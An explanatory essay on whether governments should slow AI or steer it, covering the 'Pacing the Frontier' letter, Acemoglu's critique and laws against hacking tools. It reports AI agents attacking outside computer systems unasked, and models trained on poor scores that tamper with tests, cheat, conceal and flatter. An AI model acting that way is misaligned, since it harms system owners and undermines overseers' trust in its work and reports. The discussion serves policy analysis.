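# Regulating the direction of AI rather than its pace: can bans on specific applications work?

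## The two proposals: slowing AI or steering it

Governments can try to regulate the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) or its direction. Pace regulation aims to change how fast the most capable AI systems advance, for example by making a company wait before it trains its next model. Direction regulation aims to change which AI capabilities, systems or applications people build and use. A law against selling AI tools to cybercriminals, for example, does this without changing the general speed of progress.

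The choice between slowing AI and steering it became an active political question in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that their field was moving too fast. Much of the disagreement depends on how companies make modern AI.

### One model, many applications

Older AI software usually did one job, such as filtering spam, so it was clear what a law about spam filters covered. A general-purpose model, by contrast, is trained broadly enough to serve many unrelated applications. The developer first has the model predict missing pieces of an enormous body of text, code and images, typically the next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. This stage, called pretraining, takes months and vast amounts of computing power. The developer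 later trains the model on worked examples and scored attempts so that it follows instructions, carries out long tasks and refuses some requests.

After that, adapting the model costs little. A company that wants a help desk, a contract checker or a coding assistant can write a page of instructions for the model, connect it to a database, or train it a little further on the company's own examples. All these products may be built on the same weights. An application is a particular use of AI, or a product built for that use. A capability is something a model can do, whatever anyone uses it for. For example, finding flaws in how a program handles memory is a capability. A service that scans a bank's software for such flaws and a kit that uses them to break into the bank are both applications.

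Banning an application is different from banning a capability. An application ban targets the thin layer that somebody adds after training, which includes the kit, its instructions and the shop that sells it. The model is unchanged, so another seller can build on it again. A capability ban targets the model itself, and anything the developer manages to remove is also lost to a bank whose scanner uses the same model.

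A capability is dual-use if it can serve both lawful and harmful purposes. Hacking ability is one of the clearest examples, because the same knowledge of a software flaw can be used to patch it or to break in. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released urgent fixes for flaws that had been in their software for years before someone found them with AI. Technology firms warned that some hackers were already exploiting the flaws, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline, according to a Reuters report quoted in Krugman's *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026).

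How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on who holds the weights. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can add safeguards against misuse, watch for abuse, close accounts and offer tiered access, which limits stronger capabilities to users it has checked. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it in private and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule that puts a duty on "the provider" therefore clearly applies to the developer of a model run on its own servers, but there is often nobody to whom it applies when the model is open-weight.

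### The proposal to slow down

The pace proposal takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. They wrote that these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

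The signatories were AI industry insiders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, together about three quarters of the total. Google employed 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

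In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The episode was named after one of the victims, the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026 the models could deceive and cheat, and he expected a year or two of study to reduce the danger greatly.

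The September plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

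In November, Amodei (2026) listed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights against theft and to improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

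The speed limit is a temporary ban on one application of a model, namely AI research, so regulating pace and regulating direction overlap. Amodei argues for both in the November essay, which says that developers need to steer and also to slow down. The proposed law would not replace other rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with passages in which Amodei would leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care.

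Other company heads mostly welcomed the September call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow down, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described policymakers' reactions as mixed. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

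The critics have little in common. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by hard bargaining with China. The group estimates from its own modelling that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but does not want Amodei, whose company is winning it, to set the speed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, recounts how Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has disagreed with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Smith (2026), in *Does it really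 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, now doubts that the right debate is about whether to slow down.

### The proposal to steer

People who would rather steer AI agree on even less, and some of them would vote against each other's bills.

The oldest proposal for steering AI is to regulate its uses and leave the technology alone. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, has long argued for this. Jeremy Howard, another researcher, made the same case in an April 2024 passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Howard wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He expected that if the law instead held the makers of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could go on making such tools. Brookings' *History's Message about Regulating AI* makes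 a more sweeping argument, comparing regulation of the technology itself to "regulating the wind".

Regulating specific uses of AI appeals to drafters because harm happens in a particular use, and courts already know how to deal with fraud or burglary. But this approach is less suited to products with many purposes. The European Commission drafted its AI Act around lists of risky uses in 2021, before general-purpose models were in wide use, and legislators then had to add separate rules for the models themselves.

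Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, instead wants to redirect research and investment, arguing that AI's course is still open. His proposals are mostly economic. In a July 2026 article, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu carried as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he proposed equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising and a market for high-quality data, but no bans. By October, after the Hugging Face episode, he was also recommending a measure much closer to a ban. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he proposed confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work.

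A third group would prohibit a few kinds of system outright. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Chapter 8: How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a way to prevent artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most such work. Both proposals regulate the direction of AI, because they specify what nobody may build, and both are what Howard was arguing against.

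### A use, a tool or a capability

A legislator who worries about AI and hacking can aim at three different things, and the choice matters more than the wording that follows.

One way to ban an application is to prohibit a particular use of AI. The law could make it a crime, or a more serious crime, to break into a hospital's network with the help of an AI agent. Breaking in is already illegal in most countries, so this would mainly increase the sentence. Police would still have to find the intruder, usually after the damage was done, and whoever supplied the software would go unpunished.

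The law could instead forbid the tool. A tool offence is the crime of making, supplying or holding a tool for committing another crime, and legislators have long written such offences for burglars' equipment and forgers' plates. A similar offence could cover a subscription service built on a general-purpose model and advertised on criminal forums as never refusing to write ransomware. Police could then act before anyone gets hurt. But it is hard to distinguish criminal products from lawful ones, because security firms also buy break-in software to test their clients' defences.

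An application ban can target either a use of AI or the tool itself. The second kind, a system ban, prohibits AI systems with listed traits, however they are used. In the hacking case, it might forbid the release of any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Such models exist. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that two tests of hacking skill, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show frontier agents discovering and exploiting real vulnerabilities. The US government has already temporarily restricted particular models because of their capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

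The choice of what to regulate also determines whose hacking the law covers. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to hack from AI systems that hack on their own, "not even maliciously", and considers the second potentially the most destabilizing. A ban on criminal uses or tools presupposes a criminal, but nobody had asked for the attacks in the Hugging Face episode, so a useful rule would have had to cover the agents themselves or the company running them.

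### What makes a ban workable

Hardly anyone defends criminal hacking tools, so they should be an easy case for an application ban. But public support doesn't show that a ban would work, and anyone drafting one has four questions to answer.

A ban on a specific application needs a legal definition of that application. Banning "AI that can be used for hacking" would cover every competent coding assistant, while sellers could avoid a ban on AI sold only for crime by adding a line about educational purposes. A usable definition has to fall between these, probably relying on design, marketing and intent, and courts have to be able to apply it to products that did not exist when the legislature voted.

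A regulator can more easily enforce an order against a company with servers, staff and a bank account than against an anonymous seller abroad. Enforcement is especially hard when the seller's product runs on an open-weight model, because there may be no intermediary provider that the regulator can order to cut off the service.

Break-ins and losses are the measure of whether the ban reduces harm. Arrests and closed shops are easier to count, but they can rise while the harm stays the same if customers move to another shop or learn to get the same help from an ordinary model.

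Restricting how AI is used can also burden lawful users. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) objects to Acemoglu that "walls on use" would stifle experimentation and leave it in the hands of a few. He would rather let people try things and deal with the damage afterwards. Gans was objecting to broad confinement of AI to safe domains, and a narrow ban on crime kits would burden lawful users far less. Much of the remaining burden would fall on people who test and repair software for a living, because their daily work looks like a criminal's up to the last step.

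## Whether AI is on a fixed path to superintelligence

Some people who would rather regulate the direction of AI object to the debate about pace itself. They argue that the debate assumes AI is on a fixed path to superintelligence, when nobody has shown that AI can develop along only one path or that this path leads to superintelligence. If they are right, legislators who begin by limiting the pace of AI are addressing the wrong question.

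The argument for regulating AI's direction has two premises. The first is that "faster" and "slower" make sense only along a known path. The second is that AI can develop along several paths, which differ in who benefits and in what can go wrong. The conclusion is that a society should choose a path before it argues about speed.

This conclusion also assumes that somebody can influence the direction AI takes, and that the question of speed can wait. If dangerous systems could arrive while people are still debating the direction, legislators may have to slow development first to still have a choice.

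In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI, like any other technology, can develop in different directions. They reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology develops by an inner logic that people's decisions hardly affect. They find this belief in Silicon Valley's dominant programme for AI, whose followers assume that AI has "a deep internal logic that favors automation" and picture the finished product as a system that can do everything a person can.

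### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu's version of the critique starts from the security incidents of 2026, in which agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. He thinks these happened because the companies are training models in ways that may produce what he calls "distorted intelligence", not because the models are too advanced. He considers this a simpler explanation than that of company heads, who took the incidents as a sign that models were becoming both very powerful and badly aligned.

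Acemoglu is referring to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and makes whatever earned a high score more likely. But the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a coding task counts as finished when every test passes, a model can earn full marks by tampering with the tests instead of repairing the program. Acemoglu considers several scores poor stand-ins, including user approval, engagement, completion of simple tasks and benchmark results, and he blames them for models' cheating, concealment, overconfidence and flattery.

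Acemoglu also objects that companies keep retraining an entire general-purpose model for each new task instead of building separate models for, say, legal work and code. He suspects this causes a kind of overfitting, in which a model fits its training measure so closely that it does worse elsewhere. Each round of training adds a skill but may also change the others in ways nobody can foresee. In Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), a Norwegian translation of the essay, he compares the result to a house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people ask more of it. He also likens the AI behind the Hugging Face break-in to a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work, whereas most people, he writes, see a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel.

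Acemoglu makes two claims, and the first has much better evidence than the second. The first, that training models on badly chosen scores teaches them to cheat, is well supported. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second is that adding narrow skills to one model makes it more fragile overall, so the current approach will lead to breakdown rather than superintelligence. Acemoglu presents this as a suspicion and concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. It doesn't fit well with the progress of 2026, when the same frontier models improved at mathematics, programming and security work together. Acemoglu distrusts benchmarks, but these models also found flaws in real software.

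Acemoglu recommends confining models to defined domains, as well as simpler measures that are harder to game. To confine a model, a company could train a separate one for legal work, which might never learn to break into computer systems. Or it could build a legal application that uses only some of a general-purpose model's capabilities, which Acemoglu thinks is more realistic. The second approach leaves the general-purpose model unchanged. Many companies already sell such applications, and they haven't changed the direction of AI.

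In October, Acemoglu posted seven daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans answered them. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans said it could be both, "super AND distorted", and pointed out that the worry is an old one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues the goal so competently that it ruins everything else. The machine is dangerous because it is both capable and badly aimed. A badly aimed system may still become superintelligent, and more capability makes its bad aim more harmful.

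Gans seems to be right about this, and Acemoglu's own car comparison supports him. Acemoglu concludes that people shouldn't rely on the car until it is roadworthy. That is a reason to hold back the most capable models while engineers fix them, a stricter measure than most proposals to slow AI down.

Gans supports the critique on another point. He and his co-authors on the book *Prediction Machines* have argued that in machine learning a person always chooses the objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. He thinks science fiction missed this because it gave its machines minds of their own. If people in the companies choose the objectives, other people could make them choose different ones.

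He still rejects Acemoglu's remedy because he thinks it would slow experimentation. He argues that most of today's uses of AI would not exist if governments had confined it to safe domains from the start, though he admits he is biased because he thinks his own start-up would have been banned. He is optimistic about dealing with harm afterwards because societies have learned to manage badly behaved people. But societies also control people in advance when a mistake could do enough harm, for example by licensing surgeons. Dealing with harm afterwards works best when someone can find the culprit and repair the damage, and a hospital that has lost its records to an anonymous gang usually cannot do either.

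The second question in the exchange is more openly about direction. Acemoglu asks how people can say both that AI will transform every part of life and that experts should be left to manage it. If AI is even half as important as its makers say, he writes, its direction is "for democratic institutions to decide". He lists the opposing arguments: politics is too polarized, citizens don't understand the technology, competition between companies and between the US and China will keep AI on a good course, and today's AI leaders are enlightened enough to be trusted. He finds much of this unconvincing. But his reasoning applies equally well to pace, because voters have as much claim to a say in how fast AI changes the labour market as in what kind of AI changes it.

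### Other roads

The best-known attempt to shift the debate about AI's path away from superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still transform society. They argue against both hopeful and fearful visions of AI because both treat it as something like a separate species. They expect the speed at which AI changes the world to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations can put it to use.

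In his July essay, Acemoglu similarly forecast that AI would be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years, as Huxiu reported. His example was the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

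Adoption may well be slow in schools and hospitals, where staff need reliable tools, new routines and permission to use them. There is much less reason to expect slow adoption among criminals, who don't need an organization's approval and can profit from an attack that fails nine times in ten. So AI could be a normal technology for most employers but very quickly become a problem for the people who defend computer networks.

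Some critics go further and treat superintelligence as a fantasy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the present debate to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", when AI would rapidly surpass human intelligence. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion, but an idea's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true. Acemoglu once made a similar leap in an article that described the damage AI was already doing and concluded that people should stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* compared this to saying that nobody needs to worry about a future famine because climate change is already causing hurricanes. Acemoglu's October essay is more careful, arguing that preventing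 rogue superintelligence and deciding whose interests AI serves both matter and call for different responses.

An essay in Slow Boring explains why these disputes so often make no progress. It uses the term "normalizers" for people who hold the same opinions about AI as about crypto or social media, some of whom worry about bias while others are excited about start-ups. It argues that most people who sound optimistic about AI actually doubt that superintelligence will happen. That doubt is separate from the belief that AI could develop in several ways, since a person can think that there are ten possible paths and that eight of them end in superintelligence.

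Unger and Narayanan describe an alternative in which AI works with people instead of replacing them. The idea is as old as personal computing. In slides for a White House advisory council, Acemoglu (2023) credited it to the computer scientists J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote about a symbiosis between people and machines, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment human intellect.

One of Unger and Narayanan's proposals is the "white box agent", which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works, so that a person can intervene before it finishes. To build one for medicine or law, developers would need records of how professionals get from a problem to an answer. Programmers have left such records in public code repositories, which is one reason AI is so good at programming. They think that if open-source software had never existed and coding agents had learned to produce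 finished programs in machine code, which people can't read, the agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable.

Developers can choose between these two kinds of AI, but the choice has little to do with crime. An agent that explains every step of a network break-in and lets its user take over is an example of human-AI collaboration, and it would help an inexperienced hacker. Unger and Narayanan plan to steer AI from the bottom up, through research and the market, and don't ask for prohibitions.

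### What turns a technology in one direction

The claim that policy can steer AI is based on directed technical change, an economic theory of what leads researchers to work on one technology rather than another. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous applied it to climate policy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012).

Their model has a clean and a dirty way of making roughly the same thing, such as electricity from sunlight and electricity from coal. Each researcher chooses one to work on and goes where the expected profit is higher. If every ratio below means clean divided by dirty, the choice depends on this:

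profit ratio = success ratio × (price ratio)^(1/(1−α)) × workforce ratio × quality ratio

The success ratio compares the chances that a research project succeeds. The price ratio compares the prices of the two products, the workforce ratio compares the number of workers in each sector, and the quality ratio compares the quality of existing machines. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on machines. When the profit ratio is above 1, researchers choose clean technology.

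These forces do not all favour the same technology. The price term favours the less advanced technology, because its product is scarcer and more expensive. The workforce term favours the larger sector, because more workers there will use a new machine. The quality term favours the more advanced technology, because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

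Which force wins depends on how easily buyers switch between the products when prices change. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written ε. Prices and workforces themselves depend on the quality of the machines, so once the model accounts for that, and leaving aside the current period's progress, the formula becomes much shorter:

profit ratio ≈ success ratio × (quality ratio)^((1−α)(ε−1))

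If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative and research goes to whichever technology is behind. If ε is above 1, research goes to the leader, so an early lead grows. This can happen even if nobody believes coal is the better technology in the long run, because researchers only have to notice that improving coal plants pays better this year.

Suppose that α is 1/3, ε is 3, research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones. The exponent is then 4/3, and clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. Every researcher therefore works on dirty machines, which widens the gap the next year.

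A subsidy that multiplies the return on clean research by slightly more than 2.5 would reverse this. Researchers would move to clean technology, so clean machines would improve while dirty ones did not. The government could reduce the subsidy each year and end it once clean machines had caught up, and the researchers would stay. A tax on the dirty sector would change the same ratio by lowering the return on dirty research.

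A temporary policy may still need to last decades. If machines improve by 2% a year, clean technology takes about 35 years to catch up in this example, and each year of delay adds roughly another year. Redirecting research also doesn't always end the harm. When buyers switch only reluctantly (ε between 1 and 1.5 in this example), dirty production keeps growing with the economy even after every researcher has stopped working on dirty technology, so the government needs permanent measures.

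### Whether the economics carries over to AI

Several things would have to be true of AI for a temporary push to work in the same way.

For the theory to apply, researchers would need to choose between two separate technologies, such as power plants that burn coal and plants that don't. But an improvement to a general-purpose AI model improves both a tool for checking contracts and a tool for committing crimes. Their relative quality stays the same, so subsidizing the contract tool doesn't shift research away from the criminal one. The theory fits better where the research is separate, as with a general model and a small model trained only on legal documents.

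For subsidies on narrow AI products to reduce demand for general models, buyers would also have to accept the narrow product as a substitute. A law firm might replace a general assistant with a good legal model. But if most narrow products run on general models, the two are closer to complements, like tyres and cars, and subsidising the product increases demand for the general model it runs on.

To work, the push would have to reach most of the researchers, and they would have to care about profit. A tax in one country may only move the work abroad. According to Acemoglu's July essay, the industry's devotion to automation has several causes besides profit, including an ideological attachment to superhuman machines and technology leaders' habit of underrating human skill. Researchers who believe they are building the most important invention in history may accept a large pay cut to keep working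 on it.

Finally, the harm would have to depend on how much people use the bad technology. Climate damage more or less does, so a few remaining coal plants are tolerable. With superintelligence, a single successful project might be enough to cause the harm. Hacking is somewhere in between, but the harm could continue after researchers move to other work. In the model, the quality of dirty machines never falls when researchers leave. Similarly, a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight AI model keeps it whatever happens to research budgets afterwards.

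Some of these conditions hold for taxes and subsidies aimed at labour-saving software, which are mostly what Acemoglu has in mind. The abstract of his paper on the subject, reproduced in The Living Library's *Harms of AI*, says that AI's harms come from how people now develop and use it, and that promoting competition may not be enough to contain them. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against his critics but still calls his proposals for directing technology "all too vague". Someone drafting a law would have to specify which research qualifies for the subsidy, and nobody has a test for general-purpose models as simple as measuring the smoke from a chimney.

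A ban on criminal tools meets the conditions much less well. Frontier companies earn their money from lawful customers, so shutting down every online seller of criminal tools would barely change the profits that attract researchers to those companies. The sellers mostly adapt models that others have trained. A ban might make crime harder, which could be reason enough to pass it, but it would not change the direction of AI development.

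### Steering by people who expect superintelligence

Not everyone who wants to steer AI doubts that superintelligence is coming. Bostrom, who has done much to make people take it seriously, proposed differential technological development in 2002. This means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

Bostrom is nearly a determinist about where technology ends up. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he conjectured that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. But the order still matters, because a vaccine that arrives a year before a new disease does far more good than one that arrives a year after. So even someone who thinks all these capabilities will eventually arrive has a reason to care which ones people develop first.

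Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the damage it does, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For hacking, a reliable way to keep an agent inside its assigned computer would be a safety technology. A service that repairs flaws automatically would be a defensive technology. A scanner that can report a flaw but can't write the code to exploit it would be a substitute.

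Researchers can take this approach while still working toward advanced AI, so it avoids much of the difficulty with directed technical change. But people have to know in advance which technologies will be protective. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to guide its training. They hoped to make models follow human intentions, but the method also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted. The uncertainty is worse in security, because a model that can find security flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Whether it protects anyone depends on who gets it first and how long they have it to themselves. A government that gives defenders six months with a model before criminals can get anything similar is using timing to steer AI.

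### Competition, convergence and driving in fog

People who think the path to superintelligence is more or less fixed often argue that competition favors general-purpose models. Pretraining one is expensive, but the developer can spread the cost over law firms, hospitals, programmers and students. A company that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover the cost from them alone, and it may still lose them to a general model that was trained on the same cases and can also write emails to clients.

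This convincingly explains how AI got here, but it doesn't show that AI had to go this way. The argument rests on profits, which governments can change through taxes, subsidies and public purchasing. It also shows that steering would be expensive. A government that wanted narrow models to win would have to outweigh the commercial advantage of sharing one model among all those customers for as long as that advantage lasted, which a small research programme won't do.

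A related argument is that rival companies develop similar methods and capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, yet both produced agents that broke into other people's systems, and US officials restricted models from both companies in 2026 because of similar hacking capabilities. Chinese companies, under a very different government, also rely on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. If one company gave up this approach, the others would probably reach the same capabilities a little later.

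The resemblance could come from the technology, if training on everything is the best way to make a machine competent at anything. Or it could come from the companies, which hire from the same universities, chase the same benchmarks and want the same customers. Unger and Narayanan emphasise the second explanation, and systems such as AlphaFold support them to some extent. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and it does this very well, but it can't write an email or attack a server. However, protein folding is a single well-defined problem, and nobody has shown that a collection of narrow systems can match a general model at open-ended work such as running a software project. For now, it is safest to assume that rivals will build similar systems for open-ended, valuable work such as computer security. That makes it hard for one country to change the direction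 of AI alone, although it also makes it hard for one country to slow AI alone.

The strongest reply to the critique is that a person can want to slow down without believing in a fixed path. A driver in fog slows down because the road is unclear. Amodei's proposals also don't depend on knowing where AI will end up. A company can let in outside evaluators, or wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, whichever path AI takes. The premise that "faster" and "slower" make sense only along a known path is therefore false as it stands. And if some paths are much more dangerous than others, time to tell them apart is more valuable.

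Limiting the pace of AI still requires a way to measure progress. If AI improves along many dimensions, someone must decide which of them count in judging whether a new model is "markedly stronger" than the last, and companies will then have a reason to push ahead on whatever the regulator doesn't measure. For example, if a law limits the computing power used in pretraining, developers will put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, the stage that worries Acemoglu. A law about pace therefore also affects the direction of AI, whether or not lawmakers intend it to, and they should choose that direction deliberately.

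The critique is defensible in a fairly modest form, which is that people's choices have shaped today's AI and can still change the order in which capabilities arrive, who gets them first and what kinds of products companies build around them. Nobody has shown that such choices would keep AI from reaching superintelligence, or that the question of speed can wait until people have made them. The critique is also no particular reason to ban criminal hacking tools. The case for that ban depends on the break-ins it would prevent, and is equally strong whether or not AI is on a fixed path.

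## Writing a law against AI tools made for cybercrime

Legislators outlawed software tools for cybercrime long before anyone sold a criminal chatbot. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI has to decide which tools to ban, which acts to punish, what the accused must have intended or known, whom to exempt and how severe the penalty should be.

The most influential tool offence for software is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime that countries began signing in 2001. According to the treaty's official commentary, included in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), people who want to break into computers often need "hacker tools", and their demand can create a black market. The drafters therefore wanted the law to apply before anyone uses the tools, and cited a 1929 treaty against counterfeiting money as a precedent.

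Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the EU, keeps the Budapest Convention's wording on hacking tools almost unchanged. The UN convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories in early December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Russia first pushed for the treaty, and its first drafts alarmed civil-society groups and technology companies. The United States has not signed. Still, the shared wording on hacking tools is probably the easiest starting point for any new international rule.

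### Which tools to ban

The Budapest drafters debated this question at length. They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could almost never have proved that a program had no other use. They also considered covering every tool, lawful or not, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone. They settled on programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" certain hacking offences, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools.

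Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act takes roughly the approach that the Budapest drafters had rejected. It applies to any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, so even a text editor would qualify. Liability therefore depends on what the person who made or supplied the article had in mind.

The United States has had a tool offence for bugging equipment since 1968, under section 2512 of title 18 of the US Code (*Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting devices prohibited*, govinfo). It covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The test is what the finished device is useful for, regardless of what its maker intended.

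The device in *United States v. Schweihs* was a homemade, battery-powered amplifier in a small black plastic case. Both government experts testified that it could intercept telephone calls and that someone was using it to do so at a junction box. The appeals court wrote that the conviction might well have stood if the section prohibited secret use. But the section prohibits certain devices, and an amplifier with an ordinary design isn't one of them, even if someone built it for wiretapping. A similar test for AI might miss a seller who adds a page of criminal instructions to an ordinary assistant, because the product is still mostly an ordinary assistant.

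The offence in section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, which took effect in August 2007, covers computer programs whose "purpose" is to gain unauthorised access to data or intercept it. Network administrators routinely use many of the same programs as intruders, and at first nobody knew how the courts would treat these programs. Within weeks, the magazine TecChannel had filed a criminal complaint against the federal government's IT security agency for promoting a password cracker called John the Ripper (Feil Rechtsanwälte, *Hacker-Paragraph*, 2007).

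Three people challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that did penetration tests, trying to break into clients' networks, with permission, and reporting the weaknesses it found. Another taught computer science in Berlin and gave students security tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers on a network. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

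In May 2009, the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected all three complaints (*BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07*) because none of the complainants risked prosecution if courts read the law correctly. The judges held that a program is not a hacking tool merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for hacking. Someone must have developed or modified it to commit the offence, and this purpose must be visible from outside, either in the program's design or in sales and advertising that clearly target illegal use. The judges pointed to the law on counterfeiting, which legal scholars read as excluding a good colour copier even though it can print banknotes.

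The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which it is used. The judges largely avoided this objection by asking about the developer's purpose instead. The club also argued that criminals would keep getting malware from abroad while the law made defenders' work harder, and the ruling did nothing about the foreign supply.

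The German test suits AI products quite well, because a product's advertisements and the instructions added to its general-purpose model can show what the seller wanted. It works less well when someone uploads a bare model with no description.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

A drafter could try to avoid arguments about purpose by defining the banned software by its technical features. Governments tried this in 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 countries then coordinated export controls on conventional weapons and related technology. Members agree on common lists of controlled items and write them into their own licensing rules.

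There was a good reason for the new controls. During the Arab Spring, it became clear that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts. According to Just Security, the drafters had spyware such as FinFisher in mind. FinFisher's maker sold it to secret police agencies and told them that the program used weaknesses in software updates to install itself unnoticed.

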